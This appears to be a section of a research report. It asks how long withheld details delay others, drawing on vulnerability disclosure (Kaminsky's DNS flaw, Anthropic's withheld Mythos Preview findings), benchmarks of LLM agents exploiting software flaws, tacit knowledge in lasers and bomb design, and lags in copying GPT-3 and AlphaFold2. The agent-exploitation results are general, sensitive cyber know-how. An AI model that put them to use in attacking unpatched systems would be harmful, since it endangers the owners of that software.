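Withholding the text made no difference to whether agents reached 70 per cent of the original's performance. It made the most difference at 90 per cent, and the effect there is probably larger than the table shows, because all three successes from the abstract came from Claude Opus 5, which showed signs of remembering the original each time. The other three agents reached 90 per cent in none of their nine attempts from the abstract, but in four of nine with the paper. Withholding the text of a paper like this one would therefore hinder someone who needs nearly the original's performance, but would do little to stop someone who already has the data and can use a rougher tool.

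## Does a software flaw stay hidden once its discovery is announced?

A flaw in an open-source program is already in code that anyone can read, so a searcher only has to find it, whereas an agent rebuilding a tool like ProteinMPNN has to make something new. The searcher also needs no training data, so an announcement can help only by narrowing the search. An announcement without details is therefore an unusually clean test of how much the news of a discovery reveals.

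That search can be large. In *CyberGym*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025) collected 1,507 flaws that developers had fixed in 188 open-source projects. The median project had 387,491 lines of code, and the median fix changed seven lines.

### Proving a discovery without revealing it

In coordinated disclosure, the finder of a flaw tells the software's maintainers privately, gives them time to fix it, and publishes the details later. If the finder announces the flaw before publishing the details, readers can't check the claim. A cryptographic commitment partly solves this problem.

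The finder writes a document d describing the flaw, computes h = H(d) with a hash function H, which turns a text of any length into a short string, and publishes only h. Working back from h to d is infeasible, and so is finding a different document with the same hash. When the finder eventually releases d, anyone can compute H(d) and confirm that the finder had the document when h was published. If d is short or predictable, an outsider could find it by hashing guesses until one matched, but adding random characters to d before hashing it prevents this.

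The hash of the finder's document can settle a later dispute about who knew what and when. But until the finder releases the document, the hash gives a sceptic little reason to believe the announcement, because the document could be empty.

### Kaminsky's 2008 announcement

In early 2008, the security researcher Dan Kaminsky found a flaw in the domain name system (DNS), which translates website names into the numeric addresses that computers use. An attacker could use it to send people to a fake version of almost any site. MIT Technology Review's *The Flaw at the Heart of the Internet* (2008) describes how he and other experts met secretly in March and chose a stopgap patch, partly because it would hide exactly what the flaw was. The makers of DNS software all released the patch on the same day, 8 July, because attackers often work out a flaw by studying its patch.

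Kaminsky announced the flaw that day but withheld how the attack worked. He planned to explain it at a conference on 6 August and asked other researchers not to speculate publicly for 30 days.

Halvar Flake, an expert in reverse engineering, thought this silence gave people a false sense of security. He argued that if an average person with some background in security would need N days to work out the flaw, a bright criminal might need N/4. Without public guesses, nobody would know whether N was four days or four hundred. Flake (2008) therefore published his own guess, *DNS Speculation*, on 21 July, 13 days after the announcement. He had been preparing for an exam and had read an introduction to DNS for only a few minutes every other evening or so, and he expected his guess to be wrong.

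The security firm Matasano already knew what the flaw was, because Kaminsky had briefed one of its researchers, Thomas Ptacek, who had publicly doubted him. eWeek reported that the firm responded to Flake's post by confirming on its blog that he had figured out the flaw. Matasano's post explained the flaw in detail. The firm soon removed it, but copies had already spread.

People disagreed about how much Flake had worked out. In *Kaminsky's DNS Issue Leaked?*, natron (2008) called Flake's guess a rehash of known problems and said that Matasano had filled in what was missing. In *DNS "leak"*, Sotirov (2008) said the guess was 95 per cent right and the rest was easy to work out. MIT Technology Review's later description of Kaminsky's method supports Sotirov, because Flake had the central idea and got one detail wrong. But Matasano's confirmation also mattered, because it let people stop considering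 other guesses. Within days, a project that writes sample attacks for testing had published two for this flaw, and a real attack soon followed.

DNS dated from 1983, and researchers had known about related attacks for years. Flake, who said he had done almost no work on protocols, came close to working out this flaw within 13 days of the announcement. The announcement may not fully explain his success, since he could also have learned something from the patch. The secret may also have lasted less than 13 days, because a criminal who guessed the flaw earlier would have kept quiet.

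Secrecy may also have slowed the patching it was meant to protect. The patch caused trouble with some corporate firewalls, and many administrators complained that they couldn't weigh that disruption against a danger nobody would explain. When Kaminsky gave his talk on 6 August, he said 70 per cent of Fortune 500 companies had patched, but 30 to 40 per cent of the internet's name servers were still vulnerable.

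### What Anthropic withheld in 2026

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced that its language model Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of previously unknown flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. The company gave access to the model only to selected companies and open-source developers, so that they could start fixing important software before similar models became widespread.

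In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) gave full technical accounts of a few flaws that maintainers had already patched, including a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and a 17-year-old one in a related system, FreeBSD. More than 99 per cent of all the flaws found were still unpatched, and they withheld the details of those. They described some only by type, such as a way past a smartphone's lock screen, without naming the product.

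The company published 15 hashes as commitments to documents about the withheld flaws. It promised to release each document once disclosure was complete, no later than 135 days after reporting the flaw to those responsible for the software. For a flaw reported on the day of the announcement, the deadline was 20 August.

Carlini and colleagues also explained how they had organized the search, in which they ran the model on OpenBSD about a thousand times for less than $20,000. The run that found the 27-year-old flaw cost under $50, but nobody could have known beforehand which run that would be. The difference between the two costs gives only a rough idea of how much a searcher could save by knowing where to look, because the search also turned up several dozen other findings.

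### Attempts to find the same flaws with other models

Within two days, Stanislav Fort reported that small, cheap models could recover much of Anthropic's analysis. Fort founded AISLE, a company with its own AI system for finding and fixing flaws. He argues that the system around a model matters more than the model, and AISLE would benefit if customers believed this.

In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Fort gave eight models the one FreeBSD function that contained the flaw. He also told them that the function handled network data and which value came from outside. Each model answered once, without tools, and all eight found the flaw. The OpenBSD flaw was harder. Only one model recovered the full explanation, another recovered part of it, and one declared the code secure.

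Giving a model the right function removes most of the search. If every part of a median project in Wang and colleagues' collection were equally likely to contain the flaw, identifying the right 100-line function would provide nearly 12 bits of information, compared with 3.3 bits from the news of success in the earlier worked example. Real searchers do better than chance at choosing where to look, so the true saving is smaller. Fort acknowledges that his results are an upper bound on what the models would achieve if they had to search a whole codebase.

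The perfect score on FreeBSD also seems less impressive after a later test. A reader pointed out that one of the models still reported a flaw in the corrected function, so Fort gave it to seven models, most of them three times. They raised a false alarm in 13 of 19 attempts. A model that calls nearly all code vulnerable will find the real flaws, but its user will have to check many false alarms.

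Semgrep, which sells code-scanning products, gave its models tools but less guidance. According to the online post *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?*, it asked them to look for flaws in the files that contained the FreeBSD and OpenBSD flaws. Naming the file gives less away than naming the function, but the models still didn't have to search the rest of the operating system.

AISLE's *System Over Model* goes further, claiming that a simple scanner running small models repeatedly detected the FreeBSD flaw, and that the scanner can search an entire codebase without being told where to look. This is the company's own account, and the scanner's developers already knew what flaw it needed to find.

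All these tests used flaws that Anthropic had described in detail, so they show something about how exclusive Mythos Preview's abilities were, but very little about whether the withheld flaws stayed hidden.

An experiment by Wang and colleagues is better evidence on that point, although it used older models. They had GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 search 431 projects with no description of any flaw. GPT-4.1 found 7 previously unknown flaws, and GPT-5 found 22, including 4 of those 7. So someone with a stronger model may well find a withheld flaw independently. Someone with a weaker model is less likely to, since GPT-4.1 found only 4 of GPT-5's 22. These numbers are too small to give a reliable rate.

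An attacker usually doesn't need the announced flaw, because another serious flaw in the same system works just as well. AISLE says it found three officially acknowledged flaws in FreeBSD that Anthropic had not reported, in the same release cycle in which FreeBSD credited Anthropic with three others. Withholding details protects against people looking for one particular flaw, but the news that a model has found thousands encourages people to look for others.

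### How much a description helps

Several benchmarks measure how much more often an agent exploits a flaw when it has a description of it. Fang, Bindu and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities*, tested GPT-4 on 15 publicly known flaws, giving it five attempts at each. It exploited 13 at least once when it had the public description, and 1 when it didn't. The agent could search the web in both conditions, so the description may also have helped it find more detailed accounts.

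Without the description, GPT-4 correctly identified 5 of the 15 flaws but could exploit only one of them. With the description, it exploited 13 of the 15, which must include at least three of the five it had identified without it. The description therefore seems to have supplied more than the flaws' locations.

Fang and colleagues withheld something themselves. For ethical reasons, they left their agent's prompt out of the public paper and offered it on request.

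*CVE-Bench* (2025) found that descriptions had a smaller effect on web applications. Agents exploited up to 13 per cent of the flaws when given no description and up to 25 per cent when given one. One agent did better without a description because it could find easier flaws than the one described.

Wang and colleagues gave an agent four levels of information about each flaw. It started with only the code, and they then added a description of the flaw, a record of where the program crashed, and finally the patch. The agent had to produce an input that triggered the flaw in the old version of the program but not in the patched one. GPT-4.1 succeeded on 3.5 per cent of the flaws with the code alone and 9.4 per cent when it also had the descriptions, which had a median length of 24 words. Adding the crash record and then the patch raised the rate further each time.

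| Model and test | Without a description | With a description |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, 15 flaws (Fang and colleagues) | 7% | 87% |
| Best agents, web applications (*CVE-Bench*) | 13% | 25% |
| GPT-4.1, 1,507 flaws (Wang and colleagues) | 3.5% | 9.4% |
| GPT-5, 300 of the same flaws | – | 22.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, *CyberGym* | – | 66.6% |
| Claude Mythos Preview, *CyberGym* | – | 83.1% |

The last two scores come from Anthropic's own tests, as reported in *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*. The tests presumably used the standard version of the benchmark, which supplies the description. Both may be close to the highest meaningful score. *Graduating from CyberGym Level 1*, by the security vendor depthfirst, attributes some of the remaining failures to faults in the benchmark and recommends moving to tests that require finding unknown flaws.

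The descriptions in *CyberGym* give the approximate location, type and cause of each flaw, far more than Anthropic revealed about the flaws it withheld. Someone searching from an announcement like Anthropic's is much closer to having only the code. *CyberGym-E2E* (Shi, Rheem and colleagues, 2026) tested agents using newer models from that starting point, asking them to find, trigger and patch 920 real flaws. The agents often succeeded at patching, but finding and triggering the flaws remained challenging.

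### The time needed to patch

Withholding details helps the owner of a system only if the owner installs the patch late enough to need the extra time. Let P be the day on which the owner installs it, D₀ the day on which attacks would begin if the finder published everything at once, and D₁ the day on which they begin if the finder withholds the details. Withholding then spares the owner

min(P, D₁) − min(P, D₀)

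days of exposure. Suppose attackers need three days to use a full description, and that secrecy lasts 13 days, as it did for Kaminsky. Attacks then begin on day 16 and not on day 3. An owner who patches on day 2 gains nothing from the secrecy. One who patches on day 10 avoids seven days of exposure and is never at risk. One who patches on day 60 avoids 13 days but is still exposed for 44.

Secrecy is most valuable before a patch exists, when owners have no patch to install and attackers have none to study. Once maintainers publish one, it reveals much of what the finder is withholding. Carlini and colleagues report that Mythos Preview wrote working attacks given only a flaw's public identifier and a reference to the code change that fixed it, work that had typically taken a skilled researcher days to weeks. In one case the model finished in under a day, for less than $2,000. If attackers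 can do the same, withholding the written details after the patch is out gains very little time, and owners have to install patches faster.

The wait for patches to the flaws Anthropic withheld depended largely on people. Anthropic's contractors checked each report by hand before sending it to maintainers, who then had to deal with it. Agents that write good patches could shorten part of this work, but someone still has to review and install the patches. Some old software no longer has a maintainer, and if a flaw in such a program is never patched, keeping it secret can only delay the first attack.

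## What can no written description supply?

A short description can tell a searcher roughly where a software flaw is, but many skills are harder to put into words. Most people who ride a bicycle couldn't explain how they do it, and nobody learns to ride from a manual alone. Tacit knowledge is skill that people gain through practice or personal contact and that written instructions don't convey. If an AI result depends on tacit knowledge, outsiders may struggle to repeat the result even when the authors publish everything they can write down.

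### Copying a laser

In *The TEA Set*, the sociologist Harry Collins (1974) followed one invention from laboratory to laboratory. Early in 1970, a Canadian defence laboratory announced the TEA laser, a gas laser that worked at atmospheric pressure when nobody else had got much beyond half that pressure. The equipment cost between £500 and £2,000. In the summer of 1971, Collins found seven British laboratories that had built one or were trying to. He interviewed scientists at all seven, and later at five North American laboratories that had helped pass the technique to Britain.

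Nobody he spoke to had built a working laser from written sources alone, though several had tried. The laboratories that succeeded had visited or telephoned one that already had a working laser, or had exchanged staff with it. Even after a visit, scientists often failed and had to go back or telephone again.

Part of the trouble was that the experts didn't know which details mattered. One laboratory passed on equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that they needed very precise machining, which one group of scientists found impossible. But another British laboratory filed its electrodes roughly to shape and an American one used lengths of aluminium banister rail, and both lasers worked. Collins gave a simpler example in his interview for Physics Today's *Q&A*. A circuit diagram shows a wire joining a large capacitor to the top electrode, but not how long the wire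 can be. Someone working from the diagram would naturally put the heavy capacitor on the bench, and the wire would then be too long for the laser to work. Anyone who had visited another laboratory knew to build a frame that held the capacitor close to the electrode.

Some scientists also held details back on purpose. One of the Canadians told Collins that a published article always shows that you have done something but never enables anyone else to do it. Others answered visitors' questions truthfully but volunteered nothing more. The study therefore can't show how much a completely candid paper would have helped a reader. Collins doesn't rule out reinvention either, since a British government laboratory and a French one built a more advanced version no more than six months after the Canadians.

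The delay can be much longer. Collins (2001), in *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire*, describes Russian measurements of the quality factor of sapphire, which reflects how slowly a vibration in the crystal dies away. Western laboratories did not manage to repeat them until 1999, about 20 years later. Collins attributes at least part of the delay to tacit knowledge.

Nearly all the transfers of laser-building skill that Collins mapped came from earlier dealings or personal acquaintance. A malicious group would struggle to make such contacts without attracting attention, unless it could recruit someone who already had the skill.

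### Designing a bomb on paper

In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) applied the same argument to the atomic bomb. They concluded from the history of weapons programmes and designers' recollections that tacit knowledge is crucial to the work. If design stopped and the designers trained no successors, they argued, a later generation would come closer to reinventing the bomb than copying it. They wrote in The Independent that the physicist Eugene Wigner had advised Edward Teller not to join the wartime laboratory at Los Alamos, because designing the bomb would be too easy. The laboratory eventually needed several thousand staff, many of them for engineering tasks that the physicists had underestimated.

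The article, which MacKenzie reprinted in *Knowing Machines* (1996), also discusses Iraq. The Iraqi programme searched the open literature thoroughly and bought much of the equipment it wanted from Western companies, but after about 15 years it still had no bomb. MacKenzie and Spinardi attribute this partly to a shortage of skilled people. But Iraq also had to make its nuclear material in a more difficult way after Israel bombed the reactor that may have been meant to supply it. The case therefore doesn't show how much of the failure was due to a lack of knowledge rather than a lack of materials and equipment.

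In 1964, the weapons laboratory at Livermore, California, asked two physicists with new doctorates to design a nuclear weapon using only public sources. A third joined them the next year. According to the National Security Archive (2025), the physicists in this Nth Country Experiment could use the laboratory's computers but had to communicate with the supervising committee in writing, so that nobody's facial expressions would give anything away. The laboratory expected the work to take a year, but it took about three. Afterwards, James Frank, an experienced weapons designer, told the physicists that their bomb would have gone off.

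This suggests that design can be learned from documents. The physicists communicated with weapons designers only in writing and still produced a credible design. Their report listed two advantages they had over the wartime scientists, which were about 20 years of newer publications and, as Wiener would have predicted, the knowledge that a bomb could be built. They were also unusually able. When asked whether any three physicists could have done it, Frank suggested not, and ranked these three in the top quarter of Americans with physics doctorates.

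The experiment tested only design on paper. Nobody had to obtain nuclear material or make any parts, and the final "test" was hypothetical. The report assumed that the country already had the necessary laboratories and factories. According to the report, the main expense was producing the nuclear material, at roughly $60 million for the plant and $10 million a year to run it with several hundred staff.

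Frank's verdict is good evidence, but it doesn't replace a test. MacKenzie and Spinardi report that American designers grew more confident in their computer programs during a three-year pause in testing that began in 1958. A later test showed they had severely underestimated the effects of ageing on their weapons.

The experiment and the laser study are compatible if making things work takes much more tacit knowledge than designing them. MacKenzie and Spinardi compare tacit knowledge to friction, which slows a programme down without necessarily stopping it, and they concede that they can't rule out a low-skill route to a crude weapon.

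### Why a program travels better than a laser

Machine learning resembles the Nth Country Experiment more than the laser study, because most of the work happens on a computer. Raff reproduced most of the papers whose authors he never contacted, while nobody Collins interviewed had built the laser from written sources alone. Some of Raff's papers were probably much easier to reproduce than a laser, so the comparison is loose, but the difference in success rates is very large.

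Trials in machine learning are often cheap. At the average cost in ReproBAIT, a hundred attempts to rebuild ProteinMPNN would come to less than $2,000. Feedback is also quick and detailed. A low score shows how far a program falls short, whereas a builder learns much less from a laser that doesn't light up. One British group built what it believed was an exact copy of a working laser, couldn't understand why the copy failed, and gave up. A copied program has exactly the same text as the original, although it may still behave differently on another machine.

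The skills are also widespread, partly because people have built them into software. MacKenzie and Spinardi call this "black boxing", in which a machine that anyone can buy does work that once required an expert. A student who uses a standard machine-learning library benefits from its developers' experience without having to acquire it.

This advantage is limited to the computational part of the work. An outsider might rebuild a protein-design tool from its paper in a day, but somebody still has to make the protein in a laboratory and test whether it works. Collins's argument applies fully to that laboratory work.

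### Runs too expensive to repeat

Researchers also can't rely on repeated trials when a single one occupies a thousand processors for two months. Meta trained OPT-175B on this scale between November 2021 and January 2022, aiming to roughly match GPT-3, a language model whose weights OpenAI had not released. Zhang, Roller and colleagues (2022) say in *OPT* that they largely followed the published GPT-3 settings. They still had to deal with much that no list of settings covers.

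Meta's team trained the OPT-175B model on 992 graphics processors. Hardware failures led to at least 35 manual restarts and, by the team's estimate, more than 70 automatic ones. The team also swapped out over 100 machines. For each manual restart, staff paused the run, tested the machines, removed the suspect ones and resumed from the last checkpoint, a saved copy of the partly trained model. *OPT-175B*, a web page of notes on the run, estimates that the cluster was training for only 52 to 59 per cent of the time. The true share may be higher, because the estimate relies on the best speed Meta reported.

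Training also went wrong at times, when the model's error shot up instead of falling. Zhang and colleagues could rescue the run by returning to an earlier checkpoint and lowering the learning rate, but they had to judge which checkpoint to use. They learned to pick one after which a warning sign inside the network shrank. Other remedies failed. For example, they tried a simpler training procedure, but the model soon stopped improving and they switched back.

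The published learning rates partly reflect repairs made during training. Another team that copied them exactly but had different machines or data would probably run into trouble at different points and need its own repairs. It couldn't afford to learn which ones by restarting training each time.

Meta also released the team's logbook of the run. According to Meta AI's *Democratizing access to large-scale language models with OPT-175B*, the logbook was released to help other researchers build on the work, and it shows how much computing and human effort the model took. A forum post, *Facebook Research's Metaseq Lab Notebook*, describes 114 pages covering months of round-the-clock work by nine people. Such a record makes some tacit knowledge explicit, because readers can see what the engineers tried and what happened next. But developers rarely publish complete logbooks, according to the *Salamandra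 Technical Report* (2025), which describes another family of language models.

People can't easily practise these skills on a small scale. At least 105 restarts in 63 days is about one every 14 hours. If failures rise in proportion to the number of processors, a group training on eight processors would face a failure about every 74 days, so it would have little experience of recovering a run before attempting a large one.

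Failure rates vary widely between clusters, so this is only a rough guide. *LLM360 K2* (2025) reports hardware trouble almost every week on 480 processors; at OPT-175B's rate, they would have had a failure every 30 hours. The K2 team kept spare machines ready because one processor failure forced the whole job to restart. The *Technical Report of TeleChat2, TeleChat2.5 and T1* (2025) gives an average of four days between failures, which the developers achieved partly by inspecting the hardware more strictly.

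### Processors and data

A group with all the necessary skill would still need the processors. Meta published OPT-175B's code, settings and logbook, so the model shows what obstacles remain when a developer withholds very little of the method. *OPT-175B* puts the total computation at 4.3 × 10²³ operations. At the reported speed of 147 trillion operations per second per processor, that comes to about 810,000 processor-hours, or eleven months of uninterrupted work for a hundred of the same processors. Zhang and colleagues say models of this size are difficult to replicate without significant capital.

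Meta released the weights of its smaller OPT models, up to 66 billion parameters, but shared the OPT-175B weights only with researchers who requested them. For someone who can't afford to train a model, that restriction matters far more than any gap in the paper.

The cost of computing is a serious obstacle to copying a large language model, at least until prices fall, as they did for GPT-2, but it hardly protects a small specialized tool like ProteinMPNN. Outsiders can also borrow computing power they can't afford, as Leahy and the Brown students did, though a group that had to hide its purpose would find this harder.

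Preparing training data is partly a matter of skill. Zhang and colleagues assembled theirs from existing collections and used trials on a much smaller model to identify parts that made training unstable. They removed many duplicates, and from each Reddit discussion they kept only the longest chain of replies, which cut the Reddit data by about two-thirds. Another team would need experience or many trials to work out these choices itself, but can easily copy them now that they are published.

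The OpenFold team could recompute the data it was missing, but other data has to be measured in a laboratory, and a reader can't calculate those measurements from a description of the dataset. Controlling sensitive training data could therefore be a stronger barrier than withholding a method.

### Can AI assistance replace practice?

An AI assistant might lower the barrier posed by tacit knowledge by answering questions that a novice would otherwise ask an expert. Collins's study gives one reason for doubt, because scientists twice told him of failed attempts to learn from somebody who had all the details of the laser but had never built one. An assistant that has read every account of a laboratory technique is in a similar position. It can suggest what to check when an experiment fails, and may do so better than any single expert, but it relies on what people have written down and on what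 the novice notices and reports.

In machine learning, an agent can also discover some of what a paper leaves out by practising. ReproBAIT and RECLAIM suggest that this works best when trials take little compute, although RECLAIM's agents may have failed on the papers that needed the most compute partly because they gave up early. Neither study required an agent to keep a thousand processors running for two months.

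Ordinary software already does some of that work. *Leto* (2026) presents a system for resuming training quickly after a failure. It cites figures showing that a restart on the same hardware resolved 22.7 per cent of failures across 19 large training jobs at ByteDance, and 73 per cent in a study of a 256-processor system. A program can handle such failures without diagnosing them. For the rest, someone has to find out what went wrong and repair or replace the equipment.

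## How long are the delays, and who is delayed?

Meta published OPT-175B 23 months after OpenAI announced GPT-3. *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, a 2022 Rethink Priorities study by Ben Cottier, estimates that Meta's team took 78 days from starting the project to having a trained model, then about four months to test it and publish the paper. So nearly 17 of the 23 months had passed before the project began.

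### The parts of a lag

To rebuild a withheld system, a group has to decide to try, find an approach, turn it into working code, tune the settings, and gather data and computing power. Which of these steps take longer depends on what the published description omits.

| Part of the lag | What lengthens it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding to try | Silence about the result, or doubt that it is real | Google could have built a model like GPT-3 but took about 18 months to surpass it |
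| Finding the approach | No description of the method | DeepSeek tried tree search and process rewards before giving up on both |
| Implementing it | No code or pseudocode | Baker's group had to work out how to connect the parts of AlphaFold2 |
| Tuning it | No hyperparameters, or no intermediate results to compare | The DAPO team had the right algorithm but at first scored 17 points below DeepSeek |
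| Gathering data and computing power | No training data or weights | The OpenFold team spent millions of hours of computing on recreating alignments |

These times don't simply add up, because some people can gather data while others write code. If D is the time a group takes to decide, A to find the approach, I to implement it, R to gather data and computing power, and T to tune the result, the lag is roughly

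D + max(A + I, R) + T.

Suppose D is 3 months, A is 1, I is 2, R is 5 and T is 2, so the lag is 10 months. If the original authors had released their code, I would be zero, but the lag would still be 10 months because the group would be waiting for its data. If they had released the data instead, and the group already had enough computers, the lag would be 8 months. Releasing both would cut it to 6. The delay caused by withholding code or data therefore depends on what else is missing.

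### Seven dated reconstructions

The table measures each lag from the announcement of the original to the first independent system with similar performance. GPT-3 has two entries because DeepMind surpassed it long before Meta copied it.

| Original | What its developers withheld | Independent system | Lag | Did it match? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, February 2019 | Training code, data, and weights of the larger versions | OpenGPT-2, August 2019 | 6 months | Similar perplexity on most test texts |
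| GPT-3, late May 2020 | Training code, data and weights | DeepMind's Gopher, December 2020 | 7 months | Better |
| GPT-3, late May 2020 | The same | Meta's OPT-175B, early May 2022 | 23 months | About 2 per cent less accurate |
| AlphaFold2, December 2020 | Everything except a talk and a short abstract | RoseTTAFold, June 2021 | 6 months | Somewhat less accurate |
| AlphaFold3, May 2024 | Code and weights | Chai-1, September 2024 | 4 months | Close, but apparently not exact |
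| o1, September 2024 | Learning algorithm, training problems, weights and most chains of thought | DeepSeek-R1, January 2025 | 4 months | Yes, on several tests |
| R1's reinforcement learning, January 2025 | Training data and some settings | DAPO, March 2025 | 2 months | Yes, on the one test reported |

OpenAI withheld GPT-2 mainly because it feared misuse, and that fear seems to be part of why it delayed the GPT-3 paper. Most of the remaining cases involve commercial secrets or unfinished publications.

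The table also leaves out every result that nobody managed to copy. The median lag for the six originals is five months if we use the shorter of GPT-3's two lags. But if seven other withheld results had each gone uncopied for more than seven months, the median result of the 13 would be an uncopied one. Raff avoided this bias by keeping his failures in the analysis, but no comparable list of failures exists for withheld AI systems.

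### How GPT-3 spread

OpenAI published GPT-3's design, training procedure and hyperparameters, and sold access to the model through an online service. It withheld the weights and the training code. Cottier reconstructed what happened next from public sources and from interviews or emails with about 30 experts, about 17 of whom had experience developing large language models.

Cottier counts a model as a replication if it has the same architecture, its developers trained it from scratch, and its scores are within 2 per cent of the original's. OPT-175B only just qualified, since it was about 2 per cent less accurate on average across 14 benchmarks. He calls the threshold somewhat arbitrary. With a slightly stricter one, the replication would have taken longer than 23 months. Gopher shows that a functional equivalent was possible much sooner, though it wasn't a replication by this definition.

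The only other explicit attempt he knew of came from EleutherAI, an independent research collective that Leahy co-founded after trying to copy GPT-2. EleutherAI finished GPT-NeoX-20B, a model with 20 billion parameters, in early 2022 but never matched GPT-3.

According to Cottier, the cost of computing held developers back most, followed by the difficulty of finding people with the right experience.

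| Estimate | GPT-3 | OPT-175B |
|---|---|---|
| Computing cost of the final training run | $12 million | $1.7 million |
| Total computing cost, including experiments and failures | $49 million | $6 million |
| Core team | 25 people | 11 people |

Much of the saving came from better processors, which could be up to six times as efficient as those OpenAI had used. Waiting therefore made the project much cheaper for Meta, which may explain some of the 17 months before it started. That part of the delay would have happened even if OpenAI had published its training code.

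Cottier estimates that in an average project of this kind, computing cost 16 times as much as salaries and 31 times as much as collecting the raw text. The first figure is very uncertain (his range is 3 to 81) and leaves out the cost of recruiting. Money can partly replace skill. He thinks four people with two years of relevant experience between them could have replicated GPT-3 with about $10 million for computing, because they could have afforded inefficient training and failed runs. A group with $2 million would have needed the staff and hardware of one of the top three to seven laboratories.

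Publicity about GPT-3's abilities sped up other developers more than anything else, followed by donated computing power and open-source software for training large models. DeepMind and Google already had the engineers, data and processors, but Cottier thinks they didn't appreciate how useful such models were or how predictably they improved with size. This fits the earlier argument that news of a success helps most when a rival lacks money, attention or patience. Cottier's best guess is that if OpenAI hadn't published its papers, another developer would have taken six months to make the same discovery, with a range of one to 18 months.

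But Geoffrey Irving, who worked on Gopher, told Cottier that DeepMind had begun enlarging its language models soon after he joined in October 2019, and that GPT-3 gave the effort an extra push. Counting from the start of that effort, DeepMind took about a year rather than seven months.

### How much did the missing details cost?

Cottier also estimated how much sooner two of the projects would have finished if certain materials had been public. His 90 per cent ranges are in brackets.

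| What was missing | Delay to GPT-NeoX-20B | Delay to OPT-175B |
|---|---|---|
| Code for training a model of this size | 2 months (1 to 6 months) | 2 weeks (1 to 6 weeks) |
| A large enough dataset, and code for preparing one | 4 weeks (1 to 10 weeks) | No estimate |

EleutherAI would have lost more time if OpenAI had also withheld GPT-3's hyperparameters. The group based its settings on them because it couldn't afford to search for good ones at that scale. Cottier's best guesses for how much time this saved range from two weeks to a month. He estimates that publishing every hyperparameter of a model like GPT-3 saves a group replicating it 8 per cent of the computing cost, with a range of 1 to 20 per cent.

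On these figures, the missing training code accounts for about two weeks of Meta's 23 months. But withholding the weights delayed members of the public who only wanted to use GPT-3 by close to two years, because anyone with suitable hardware could have run the model as soon as OpenAI released them. An estimate of how many months secrecy delayed GPT-3's spread therefore needs to specify what OpenAI would have released instead.

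All of these are one researcher's estimates, and he had to imagine what would have happened. He warns that some of his data could be wrong by a factor of ten, that he studied only a few cases in one field, and that many of his conclusions depend on argument and intuition. He did most of the research between April and August 2022, when far fewer organizations had trained a model of this size.

### The gap between open and closed models

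Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, measures a broader kind of lag using its Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, Epoch took the best open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download) and found the most recent date on which the best model of any kind was not significantly better. The gap between the two dates averaged four months, or six months if the open model had to have the higher estimated score.

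For example, the Chinese company Moonshot released the open-weight model Kimi K2.6 in April 2026, and it scored 151.6 on the index. OpenAI's GPT-5, from August 2025, scored 150.0, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro, from November, scored 153.5. Kimi K2.6 therefore scored higher than GPT-5, a closed model released eight months earlier, but lower than Gemini 3 Pro, a closed model released five months earlier. The average difference at any one time was 8 points, similar to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

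The gap has not changed much for years. Epoch AI previously found an average gap of three months between January 2023 and October 2025, and the newsletter Interconnects reports that the gap on the same index has stayed between roughly three and seven months since DeepSeek-R1. Both sources have doubts about the comparison. Open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, perhaps because their developers work harder at improving scores on public ones, and leading companies sometimes don't release their most capable models. Epoch's figure may therefore be too low. Interconnects objects that the tests run every model in a simple standard set-up rather than in the coding software its developers train it to use.

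In computer security, where misuse is a more direct concern, the gap may be longer. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* estimates it at six to seven months as of October 2026. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports that the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated four to seven months, down from six to ten.

None of these figures measures the effect of withholding alone. Developers of open models often have less computing power than the leading closed laboratories, so they would probably still trail if those laboratories published every setting. The secrecy is also incomplete, because rivals can read what the laboratories do publish and may be able to train on the closed models' answers. Developers of open models also do their own research and can match a closed model's score by a different method, so they may never have needed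 the withheld details.

Epoch also starts counting only when a company releases a closed model, which may be months after the company finished it. An open developer may have been working on its own model long before that release. The index therefore measures how soon the public gets comparable abilities, but not how long anyone took to reconstruct a particular method.

### Why the dates are hard to interpret

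Individual lags have similar problems. Some rivals were already close to matching the result, as DeepMind was with GPT-3 and Baker's laboratory was with AlphaFold2, so their lags understate how long a group starting from nothing would take.

Other successes stay hidden. DeepMind had trained Gopher by December 2020 but didn't publish the paper until December 2021, and Cottier estimates it could have published nine months earlier. Anyone watching only public announcements in summer 2021 would have missed a model better than GPT-3. States and criminal groups might never announce a success, and few groups of any kind publicize their failures.

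Famous results also attract more groups trying to copy them, which shortens the time to the first copy even if no single group works faster. Suppose each group has the same chance of succeeding every month and would take 24 months on average. If 12 groups work independently, the first will succeed after an average of two months. A two-month lag for a famous language model is therefore consistent with a two-year wait for a lone group working on an obscure result. This example exaggerates the effect, because no group can finish in its first few days, but the time to the first copy is still a poor estimate of how long a particular group would need.

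Finally, nobody can observe how fast the same people would have copied the same system if its developers had released everything. ReproBAIT comes closest, because the same agents worked with and without the full paper. But it supplied the data in both conditions and measured how good the tools were after 12 hours, not how long the agents needed to reach a given standard.

### Laboratories, states, small groups and novices

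Missing details don't delay leading laboratories much. DeepMind surpassed GPT-3 without its code or weights, and if OpenAI's account is right, at least five groups had privately replicated GPT-2 by August 2019. Cottier doubts that anything OpenAI released about GPT-3 made much difference to Google or DeepMind, except the insight that such models were worth building. For developers like these, deciding to build a similar model may be the longest part of the delay.

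There is very little evidence about state programmes. Cottier is 85 per cent confident that no state laboratory working alone had produced a publicly known model like GPT-3 within two years. The governments he studied generally supported other organizations. French research agencies, for example, gave €3 million of computing to the international project that trained BLOOM, an open model of about GPT-3's size. A secret programme wouldn't appear in his survey. A state could presumably pay for computing more easily than recruit engineers. It might also steal the missing files, in which case leaving them out of a paper would cause no delay. Cottier's study doesn't cover leaks or espionage.

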